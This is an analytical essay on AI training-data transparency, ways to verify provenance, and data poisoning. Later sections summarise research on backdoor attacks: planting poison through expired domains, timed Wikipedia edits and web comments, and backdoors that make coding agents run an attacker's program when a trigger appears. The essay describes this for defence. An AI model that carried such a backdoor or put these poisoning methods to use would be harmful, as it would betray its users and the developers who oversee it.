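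Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require developers to disclose facts, such as the sources of data, because laws that require judgements, such as an assessment of possible bias, are harder to defend. Safety researchers could work within that limit, because an investigator needs addresses and dates more than the developer's opinions, and a bias researcher with enough facts can assess bias independently.

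Fear of lawsuits may explain more of the secrecy than either of xAI's arguments. A detailed list of sources can give copyright holders evidence for a claim, and Anthropic's settlement over pirated books showed how expensive such claims can be. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind Grok over allegedly pirated books.

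Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that developers have become less open, and attributes this to competition and a wish to avoid liability. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that OpenAI told California lawmakers in December 2025 that they shouldn't require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training corpus.

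The web addresses of pages used in training would help investigators find planted text, but they would also help publishers prove copying. A company that withholds the addresses to avoid giving them to publishers also keeps them from investigators.

### Would longer lists help?

Orr doubts that more detailed summaries would produce accountability. A list of contents shows what is in a corpus but not why the developer chose it. The public doesn't know how companies' crawlers find new pages or decide which to fetch first, and Orr cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make improvised decisions look orderly, which hides the points where someone could have objected.

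This criticism is strongest for bias. Ai2's filters discarded most of the documents Ai2 started with, and a list of the domains that the remaining documents came from wouldn't show whether a filter had removed text in one dialect more often than text in another. To check that, a researcher would need the filter's rules and a sample of what it rejected.

This argument is weaker for poisoning. Someone who has found a malicious page needs to know whether and when a crawler fetched it and which models were trained on the crawled copy, but not why the crawler fetched it. More granular records would help that person even if nobody explained the reasoning behind them. Orr is right that the existing summaries provide neither the reasons nor the detail.

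### Safe harbours and confidential disclosure

Governments could reduce the legal risk of disclosure by creating a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from certain legal consequences if they meet its conditions. The US aviation regulator, for example, usually waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA, because the regulator values the information more than the fine.

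A broad rule protecting AI developers might stop plaintiffs from using a developer's provenance records as evidence of infringement. Creators would have good reason to object, since those records may be the only evidence they could get. A narrower rule would protect only reports that a developer files after finding poisoned or hazardous data. It would deprive creators of much less evidence and encourage developers to share the information that other companies using the same dataset need most urgently.

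The other option is to give the details to a regulator in confidence. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data*, a briefing for state legislators, discusses transparency towards oversight and auditing bodies as well as the public. In the EU, Annex XI of the AI Act already lists technical documentation that providers must give the AI Office on request, including the provenance of the training data and how the provider selected it, filtered it, and checked it for unsuitable sources and bias. This covers much more than the public summary. China similarly requires developers to explain their training data to regulators, and requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

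Confidential access is practical even for very large corpora. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. A regulator could arrange the same access for safety inspectors without revealing publicly where to find hazardous material.

If developers disclosed only to a regulator, it would need the staff and skill to examine corpora of trillions of tokens, and outside researchers couldn't look for what it missed. A regulator that received only documents describing the data would also have to trust them, unless it had a technical way to check that they described the data the developer actually used.

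## Can an outsider check that a provenance record is true?

A regulator who receives a provenance record in confidence still has to decide whether to believe it. The evidence it needs depends on what the record claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An item is in the corpus | The flood article is in it | The item's place in a corpus the developer can no longer alter |
| An item is not in the corpus | A dangerous laboratory protocol is not in it | A search of the whole corpus |
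| The model learned from this corpus and nothing else | The developer added no undeclared data | A check on the training run, from the first weights to the last |

Without evidence about the training run, the other two claims concern only a set of files, which may not be the files the model was trained on.

### Committing to a corpus

A developer can publish a commitment to the contents of a corpus without showing the corpus to anyone. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint. The developer can't change the data afterwards, but can reveal chosen parts and prove that they match the fingerprint.

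One common form is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With eight documents, it looks like this:

```
root:        h12345678
           h1234         h5678
         h12    h34    h56    h78
        h1 h2  h3 h4  h5 h6  h7 h8

h12 = H(h1, h2), and so on upwards
```

The developer publishes only the root. If the flood article is document 3, the developer can prove that it is in the corpus by giving the reporter the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes the article to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the published root, the article is in the corpus.

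Each doubling of the corpus adds one hash to the proof. For a billion documents, the proof needs about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, and these take up less than a kilobyte. But the reporter needs the exact text the developer hashed, the stripped version, not her web page.

Proving that a document is absent is harder, because three hashes show only what is at one position, and the dangerous protocol could be at any of the others. The developer could give an auditor every document's hash to search. Alternatively, it could sort the documents by hash and reveal the two neighbours between which the missing hash would fall, but the auditor would then need proof that the whole tree is in order. Both methods detect only exact copies, so a regulator looking for dangerous content has to search the text itself. It can use the root to confirm that it is searching the corpus the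 developer committed to.

A root also can't show that anyone trained on the corpus, since a developer could commit to a clean corpus and train on another one. It doesn't guarantee that labels are true either, though it can keep them fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes sources and licences in the commitment along with the data, which prevents a developer from quietly changing a licence label later.

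### Checking the training run

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to hold training data, points out that a developer could cheat by training first on privately scraped data, then on the trust's data, and showing the trust only the second stage. A check therefore has to cover the whole run, from its starting weights onward.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called this problem proof-of-training-data and proposed an early set of tests for it. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then makes three main checks:

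1. *Retraining.* The verifier repeats a stretch of training between two checkpoints and compares the results. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the test allows a small difference.
2. *Recent memory.* A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The verifier checks that each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it.
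3. *Data order.* A hash of the whole dataset determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later swaps one document in the record, the hash gives a different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints.

The second check compares losses, which measure how badly a model predicts a text. For a document d and a checkpoint W:

```
memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unused texts − loss on d
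```

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of cheating on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also confirmed the memory effect on models of up to one billion parameters. With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks used 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining.

In one test, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code, equal to 5% of the declared data, to one of the 18 stretches between checkpoints. The memory check missed it because a verifier can't test texts it doesn't know about. But the weights changed by a suspicious amount in that stretch, and repeating the training for that stretch exposed the addition. A smaller addition confined to a few stretches would go undetected. The researchers therefore say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours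 that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, because the data doesn't exist before the run starts.

The verifier must also see the data and weights, which many companies would refuse to show. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that avoids this for customers who pay a company to fine-tune its private model on their data. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and gives the customer hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. The customer later picks some blocks at random. A protected area of the company's hardware recomputes those blocks and reports only whether they match the hashes.

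Checking a sample catches widespread cheating much better than rare cheating. If a company tampered with k of N blocks and the customer checks m of them, then

```
chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^m
```

Checking 20 of 1,000 blocks would catch a company that tampered with 100 of them about 88% of the time, but only 2% of the time if it tampered with one. That is a serious weakness if the concern is a small amount of harmful data.

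### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For training, the developer commits to the corpus, the starting weights and the final weights. Software then turns the arithmetic of each training step into equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy all of them. If the developer had used undeclared data, the equations would not connect the starting weights to the final ones, so a complete proof would show that the model learned only from the committed corpus.

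*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system, ZKAudit, that extends this. Once the developer has proved that the weights came from the dataset, auditors can ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden data. A regulator could, for example, ask whether any document contains a certain passage. This is the most complete way to check all three claims, but so far it works only for tiny models. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ZKAudit took 328 seconds per training step on an image model with 3.5 million parameters, and another system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds per step on a model with 10.1 million.

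Larger models are feasible if the proof covers less. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds to make the commitments. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per step, proving one pass through 10,000 examples would take a single graphics processor 29 days, not counting the commitments. The proof takes the original model as given, so it can't show what happened in pretraining.

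Akgül and colleagues report much faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, but for a model whose size Xia and colleagues list as not reported, so the speeds aren't comparable. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) saves time by not proving every training step. It links a model to authorised datasets through signed metadata and a commitment to the weights. A proof that skips steps gives less protection against a developer adding data during the skipped steps.

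In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, by adding up results from tests of the separate operations. The method stops a developer from substituting another model during an audit, but the proof doesn't cover training, so it doesn't establish what the model learned from. They warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

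### Trusting the chip

The fastest method uses processors that can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can check this signature, a process called attestation, to learn which program is running. If that program hashed the corpus while reading it, began from random weights and signed the final weights, the result would be strong evidence of what the model learned from.

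*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much this protection slows training on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 processors. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it, a slowdown of 13%. The slowdown was 11% for a model with a different design and about 43 billion parameters. Training the 41-billion-parameter model with less precise numbers raised its slowdown to 24%. Nearly all of the delay came from encrypting the traffic between processors.

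These slowdowns are small enough for commercial use, but the authors work for a company called Confidential.ai and didn't test whether the protection withstands attack. They also didn't measure training across several machines, which large pretraining runs require. The protection blocks the usual fast route between machines, so the slowdown could be much greater in those runs. Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to train a large model entirely inside protected hardware, partly because many kinds of processor lack the feature. An outsider must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult for a government that regards the manufacturer's country as a rival.

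| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training steps (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA steps (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion | Up to 249 seconds per one-example step, plus commitments |
| Attested hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | 10–13% slower, or 24% with less precise numbers |

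### Testing a model without the developer's help

A developer who has something to hide won't supply checkpoints or proofs, but membership inference needs only the model. In the simplest version, the tester measures the model's loss on a text and compares it with the loss on similar texts that weren't in its training data. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text.

Membership inference works poorly for large language models. Akgül and colleagues cite statistical analyses which found that it cannot reliably confirm or refute that a model learned from a particular record. One reason is that a pretraining run may use a document only once among billions, so the document leaves little trace. The memory effect that Choi and colleagues found is strongest just after the model learns from a text, but an outsider has only the finished model. Many texts also exist in several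 versions, so a low loss on the flood article may come from training on another newspaper's report that quotes it.

The choice of comparison texts can also make a membership test give the wrong answer. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors, then ran a standard membership test with ChatGPT-written conversations for comparison. The test rated the ChatGPT conversations, which the model had never seen, as more likely to be training data. Huang and colleagues explain that machine-written text is simpler and therefore easier to predict.

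Dataset inference combines the weak signals from many documents. If the average difference in loss is δ, the spread between documents is σ and the owner has n documents, the strength of the evidence is roughly

```
z = (δ / σ) × √n
```

Researchers often treat a z of about 2 as the minimum for a finding. If δ is 2% of σ, one article gives a z of only 0.02, but 40,000 articles give a z of 4. A newspaper could therefore have enough articles to make a case when one of its reporters doesn't. A regulator looking for 200 planted pages would get a z of only 0.28. But adding documents doesn't fix a bad comparison. If the newspaper's unpublished drafts are slightly harder to predict than its finished articles, a large sample can produce what looks like strong evidence against a developer that never trained on the articles.

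### The August 2026 audit

Huang and colleagues designed their own audit for someone who can only ask a model questions and read the answers. It has three steps:

1. The auditor collects sample outputs, starting from neutral prompts and then using altered versions of the model's own answers as new prompts. Prompts taken from the owner's dataset could lead an innocent model to imitate it.
2. A program scores how closely the outputs match the dataset in both meaning and choice of words, from 0 to 1.
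3. The auditor recalculates the score on many random resamples of the texts, and reports use of the dataset only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 0.5.

They tested it on three models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on two medical datasets and one dataset of court judgments. In each case they also scored a similar dataset from another source, such as judgments from Arizona instead of Delaware. Some tests included attempts to disguise the training data.

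The audit correctly reported use 95.62% of the time and falsely reported it 4.38% of the time. These rates are probably optimistic, because they are averages over a range of thresholds that Huang and colleagues chose because the audit worked well there. Some results were close, and the interval for the weakest true match, 0.513 to 0.602, was only just above the cutoff. In a further test on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, which they fine-tuned on 3,000 medical texts, the interval was further above the cutoff, at 0.82 to 0.90.

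The audit identifies a source rather than particular documents. Huang and colleagues counted a match as correct even when the owner's reference texts and the training texts were different documents from the same source. A developer who had lawfully obtained other conversations from the same clinic could therefore fail the audit. The tests covered only fine-tuning, where a few thousand similar texts can change how a model writes. A dataset that was a millionth of a pretraining corpus would be much harder to detect.

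### Marking data in advance

Owners can avoid the problem of finding fair comparison texts by putting a canary, a unique random string, in a document before publishing it. The owner could generate 1,000 such strings, publish one chosen at random and keep the other 999 secret. If the model has never seen the published string, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it assigns that string the highest probability of the 1,000. An owner who treats that top ranking as evidence of training therefore knows the test's false-positive rate.

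In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) propose putting canary strings in especially dangerous data so that its producers can detect unauthorised training. Honest developers can also search for the strings and leave out the files that contain them. If the test doesn't detect a string, the developer may still have trained on the data. The model may not have memorised a string that appeared only once, or cleaning software may have deleted the string and kept the dangerous text. The test also needs the model's probabilities for each string, which a commercial service may not provide.

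A data watermark is a faint pattern spread through many documents, for example by favouring certain words. The data's owner later looks for the pattern in the model's outputs. A watermark is harder to delete than a single string, but Huang and colleagues object that watermarks make the data less useful, can fail if someone rewords the text, and cannot help with data that has already leaked.

### The same proof with different tolerances for error

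A novelist may suspect that a company trained a model on her book, and a regulator may suspect that it trained one on a forbidden protocol. Both need evidence that a particular text was in a particular model's training data, but they can tolerate different mistakes. If the novelist sues because of a false positive, she accuses an innocent company, so she needs a very low false positive rate. A false negative could lead her to give up a claim she might have won. For the regulator, a false negative could leave a dangerous model in use, while a false positive may lead only to an unnecessary inspection.

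Suppose a regulator ran the August audit on 1,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of which had used a forbidden dataset. At the reported error rates, the audit would flag nine or ten of those 10 models and about 43 of the others. Fewer than one in five of the flagged models would have used the dataset. The results would help the regulator choose which developers to inspect, but they would be far too unreliable to justify fines.

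The regulator could then require the flagged developers to open their corpora and prove which data they used. A novelist would need a court order or a law like Japan's code to get the same answer. A published Merkle root doesn't remove that need, because the developer still chooses whose questions to answer.

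## Can provenance records prevent data poisoning?

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some attackers want to make the model less accurate in general, while others want to give it a backdoor. A backdoored model works normally until its trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the input, so ordinary tests seldom reveal the backdoor.

Provenance records can show where data came from and whether it has changed since a curator collected it. Checking for changes is straightforward, but telling from the source alone whether somebody planted the data is much harder.

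### Images that change after collection

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that when an image dataset holds only web addresses and captions, the image now at an address may not be the one the curator saw. They called attacks that exploit this difference "split-view poisoning". The attacker needn't break into anything, because anyone can buy a domain name after it expires.

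In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60 a year by buying the domains that hosted them. Carlini and colleagues tested such an attack on a private copy by replacing 1,000 images whose domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The trained model misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains, set them to return only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned.

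Hashes prevent this attack:

```
curator:     h = SHA-256(image when collected)
downloader:  keep the image only if SHA-256(image now) = h
```

Checking an image against the hash its curator recorded is the clearest case for provenance records. Nobody has to judge who is honest, and an attacker who later buys the domain hosting the image can't make a different image with the same hash. The check doesn't help if the image was already poisoned when the curator hashed it.

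When Carlini and colleagues began, only two of the ten datasets they studied included hashes, and people mostly ignored them. For each of these two, the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that could verify the hashes. They then contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now include hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

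Strict hash checking discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-save their pictures. Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, has 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes.

About 175 million of the images in LAION-400M had changed by April 2022, five months after the version Carlini and colleagues used as their baseline, and 183 million had changed by August. The researchers counted changes with software that compares what images show, so exact hashes would have rejected at least as many. A builder who required matching hashes would therefore have lost over 40% of the dataset. The researchers also inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious, so it appears that nobody had carried out the attack the hashes are meant to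 block.

Using perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep most of those images. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match such a hash, much as an altered photograph can be matched to the original's Content Credential.

A better compromise may be to discard changed images only from domains that have also changed owners. Carlini and colleagues used this combination to search for real attacks. Among the Conceptual Captions domains with more than ten images, only one met both conditions, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The rule would probably remove far fewer images than strict hashing, but it would miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying it.

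### Waiting before taking a snapshot

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because training corpora use periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually remove malicious edits quickly, but any edit still live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of the documents in an English snapshot. They acknowledge that account blocks and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below that.

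They proposed two timing defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a whole day, so that an attacker couldn't predict when a given article's turn would come. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so the share of articles protected would be roughly

```
1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%
```

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot.

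Both defences rely on the edit history, which is a detailed provenance record, and on people who read the edits. They work less well for articles with little activity and for languages with few moderators. Most of the web has neither an edit history nor moderators.

### How little poison a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and the attack failed with only 100 documents. These results contradict researchers' earlier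 assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a corpus, which would make large models harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned a Meta model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive post-training, but they found that further training on clean data gradually weakened another simple backdoor.

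In October, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous behaviour would survive post-training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned, then put each model through three clean post-training stages to make a command-line agent, which does tasks by typing commands into a computer. When the trigger appeared, the backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

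Hu and colleagues' headline result is a 92.7% success rate for a model with four billion parameters. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent gave the malicious command at least once. This is a reasonable measure of the danger, because a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The success rate per attempt was 50.9%.

These figures are for an ordinary trigger, a type of text that could already be on the victim's computer. The attack was much weaker with a rare trigger, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it.

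| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary trigger | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% within 32 attempts, 50.9% per attempt |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% within 32 attempts, 1.8% per attempt |
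| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% within 32 attempts |

The last row comes from a single training run, and the same run at the 0.1% rate gave 20.0%, so it is weak evidence about the exact number. The row also doesn't show how well the ordinary trigger would work with so little poison. The stronger attack used half a million documents, far more than 250, so the low number for gibberish may not apply to complicated behaviour.

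Even so, poisoned documents can be a tiny share of a corpus. The 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, which would be one token in 14 million in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion tokens). Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model at that size. If they were, a developer who read 1,000 random documents from the 9.8 billion left after Ai2's deduplication would have about a 1 in 39,000 chance of seeing any of them.

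The evidence on larger models is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor survived better in bigger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for poison that made models favour one company over its rival. Post-training left about 40% of that effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in one with 709 million. The results may differ because ordinary conversations in post-training can correct a general preference but may never include a backdoor's trigger.

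### True records of planted text

An attacker could set up a website about boat maintenance and put poisoned pages on it. A perfect provenance record would accurately list the address, the capture time and the licence the attacker chose, but nothing in it would distinguish the site from a hobbyist's.

The problem is worse when the attacker uses somebody else's site. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would get from a typical web page into a training corpus:

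```
page has comments                          3.4%
comment survives conversion to plain text  71.9%
page survives filtering                    5.5%
all three                                  0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%
```

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Ai2's Dolma 3 (0.067%). The researchers simulated the comments on saved copies of pages, so they did not test whether sites' spam filters would have stopped them. The corpus filters gave little protection, since pages with natural comments survived only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with simulated ones.

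If someone left a poisoned comment under a newspaper article, the corpus record would correctly list the newspaper as the source of the page, and a filter that accepts everything from that newspaper would admit the comment too. Corpus builders could avoid this by recording which part of a page each passage came from and excluding comments, even on trusted sites. They would lose some useful discussion, but they wouldn't have to identify the attackers.

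### Rules about sources

Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources, giving less weight to anonymous web text, and screening for poison. A developer could turn these suggestions into three rules that don't require knowing what the poison looks like.

A developer using trust tiers sorts sources by how hard it is for a stranger to add text to them. Court judgments and edited reference works might go in the top tier, established websites in the middle and unknown sites at the bottom. The developer then takes less from the lower tiers or filters them more strictly. Carlini and colleagues are sceptical of this approach on the open web, where they call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". They suggest that developers might instead accept an image and its caption only if many different websites carry the same pair. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but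 the rule would also exclude most original material, which appears in only one place.

A limit per source caps how many documents any one site may contribute. If the limit for unproven sites is 10 pages, planting 250 pages takes at least 25 sites. The developer should count sites with the same owner or hosting account together, because an attacker could otherwise register more domains. The limit has to be higher for proven sites, because a cap of 10 would exclude nearly all of a newspaper's archive. The limit doesn't stop an attacker from planting comments across hundreds of genuine sites.

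Quarantine means holding back pages from new domains for some months. It resembles the delay proposed for Wikipedia, but waiting helps only if somebody is looking for problems in the meantime. A developer could check quarantined domains against lists of sites that security companies have reported since the crawl. The waiting period should restart when a domain changes hands, because otherwise an attacker could buy an expired domain and inherit its reputation.

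Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested these rules against a real poisoning attempt, so how much they would help is uncertain. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. If an attacker planted 250, the rules would have to block 60% of them to let only 100 through. If the attacker planted 2,500, they would have to block 96%.

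False alarms matter much less in pretraining, since Ai2 already discards most of the pages it starts with. A developer can reject a million unpoisoned pages from unknown sites without losing much. The harm falls mainly on small sites, and on languages and communities that have few established sites.

These rules need provenance data that many corpora no longer have. A developer can't apply a limit per source to SlimPajama, which has no web addresses. Deduplication can also put a document in the wrong tier, for example when it replaces a newspaper's address with an aggregator's. Many reputable news sites also block AI crawlers, so a developer who respects those blocks has fewer trusted sources.

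Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data and that controlling what the agent does is more practical. A developer can restrict the agent's access to the computer, require a person to approve risky commands, or screen each command before it runs. These controls work regardless of where the poisoned data came from. They would be a sensible backup even with good source rules.

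### Retraining without each source

In 2017 an IBM team proposed using provenance to find poison before anyone deploys the model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, start from the idea that an attacker can usually compromise only some sources. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the untrusted data by source, such as the sensor or user account that supplied it.
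2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another without one group.
3. Test both on a small set of data known to be clean.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, remove the group for good, then repeat with the next one.

In symbols, the method removes group i if

```
accuracy(all data − group i) > accuracy(all data)
```

Grouping records by source makes poisoned data easier to detect. Removing one bad record seldom changes a model's accuracy measurably, but removing every record from a compromised sensor may. Testing groups also requires far less retraining than testing records one by one.

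The team proposed a version for developers who have no clean test set. It splits all the data randomly into training and test halves. To assess a source, it removes that source's records from both halves, so that poisoned records can't influence the test of their own source. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned records from only the training half made accuracy appear to fall from 82% to 78%. Removing them from both halves raised accuracy to 93%, and the method correctly identified the compromised source.

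Baracaldo and colleagues mainly tested the version with clean test data, using simulated devices and a simple two-class model. The table shows average accuracy in three of their settings.

| Records per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Provenance method | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |

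The method often helped a great deal, but in the second row it did worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that mistakenly removing a clean group does more damage when groups are large. They also assumed in their tests that nobody could forge the source labels and that compromised devices sent only poisoned data.

The method misses backdoors because it was designed to stop attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. A backdoored model is accurate on clean test data, so removing the poisoned group doesn't improve its score. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. If applied to these scores, the method would keep the poisoned data.

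Adding the trigger to the test set would solve this, but the defender doesn't know the trigger until an attack is discovered. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2018 description of IBM's project, recommends the provenance method for poison that reduces accuracy and a separate method for backdoors. The method for backdoors checks whether a model's internal calculations for examples with the same label fall into distinct clusters. It was over 99% accurate on two image datasets, but it relies on labels, which ordinary web text doesn't have.

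Retraining also takes too much computation to be practical for pretraining. Hu and colleagues needed 4.5 days on 16 processors to pretrain their largest model, which is small by current standards. Repeating that 1,000 times, leaving out a different group of sources each time, would take the same processors more than 12 years. The method is more realistic for fine-tuning on data from a dozen suppliers.

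### Post-training datasets

Post-training data is easier to protect, because there is less of it and it usually comes from known publishers. Hu and colleagues used about 135,000 examples in one post-training stage. If 250 of those were poisoned, a developer who read 1,000 examples chosen at random would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, though they might not recognise it.

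An attacker who does get poison into this stage can cause serious harm. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Developers often download both from public sites, so in addition to a record of the data, they need to know who made the checkpoint they started from and what it was trained on.

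The hashes, signatures and provenance database that the NSA and allied agencies recommend suit this situation better than they suit web crawls. If an attacker swaps a file on a hosting site, its hash or signature will no longer match. But every check will pass if the publisher is malicious or has unknowingly collected poisoned data. After an attack, the database still helps investigators find out which models used the file.

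Developers also shouldn't rely on a single test just after fine-tuning, because later training can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two models on poisoned data, and at first the backdoor worked at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning with clean data and an unaltered reward, it worked 40% to 98% of the time on inputs like those used in that training, and 13% to 30% of the time on others. The poisoned data had taught the models to call an outside tool that the attacker controlled. Because the attacker could make the tool always return correct answers, calling it earned higher rewards than the models' own attempts, so reinforcement learning trained the models to call it more often.

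A provenance record for only the last stage would therefore show no problems. Automated screening was no substitute in this experiment, since only 4.5% of the items that language-model auditors flagged were actually bad. Zhang recommends monitoring models during and after reinforcement learning. A complete lineage would help decide which models to monitor most closely, because it would show which ones had an untrusted dataset anywhere in their history.

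### Artists who poison their own work

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. In January 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that alters an artist's images in ways people barely notice. An image generator trained on enough of the altered images learns false associations. The developers present it as a way to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that companies have a reason to pay artists instead.

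Many artists would call poisoning their own images self-defence, since a company that ignores their refusal has little ground to complain. For the developer's security team, the images are still poisoned data, and provenance records make them look unusually trustworthy because the artist is a real person with a long-standing website and a signature on the picture would be genuine. A system that ranks sources by authorship would probably put these images in its most trusted tier.

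Opt-out signals are more useful for avoiding images poisoned with Nightshade than for avoiding data poisoned by a hidden attacker, who wants crawlers to collect it. Artists who use Nightshade usually don't want companies to train on their pictures, and may well have published a refusal. A developer who obeys refusals will avoid many of the poisoned images without needing to detect them.

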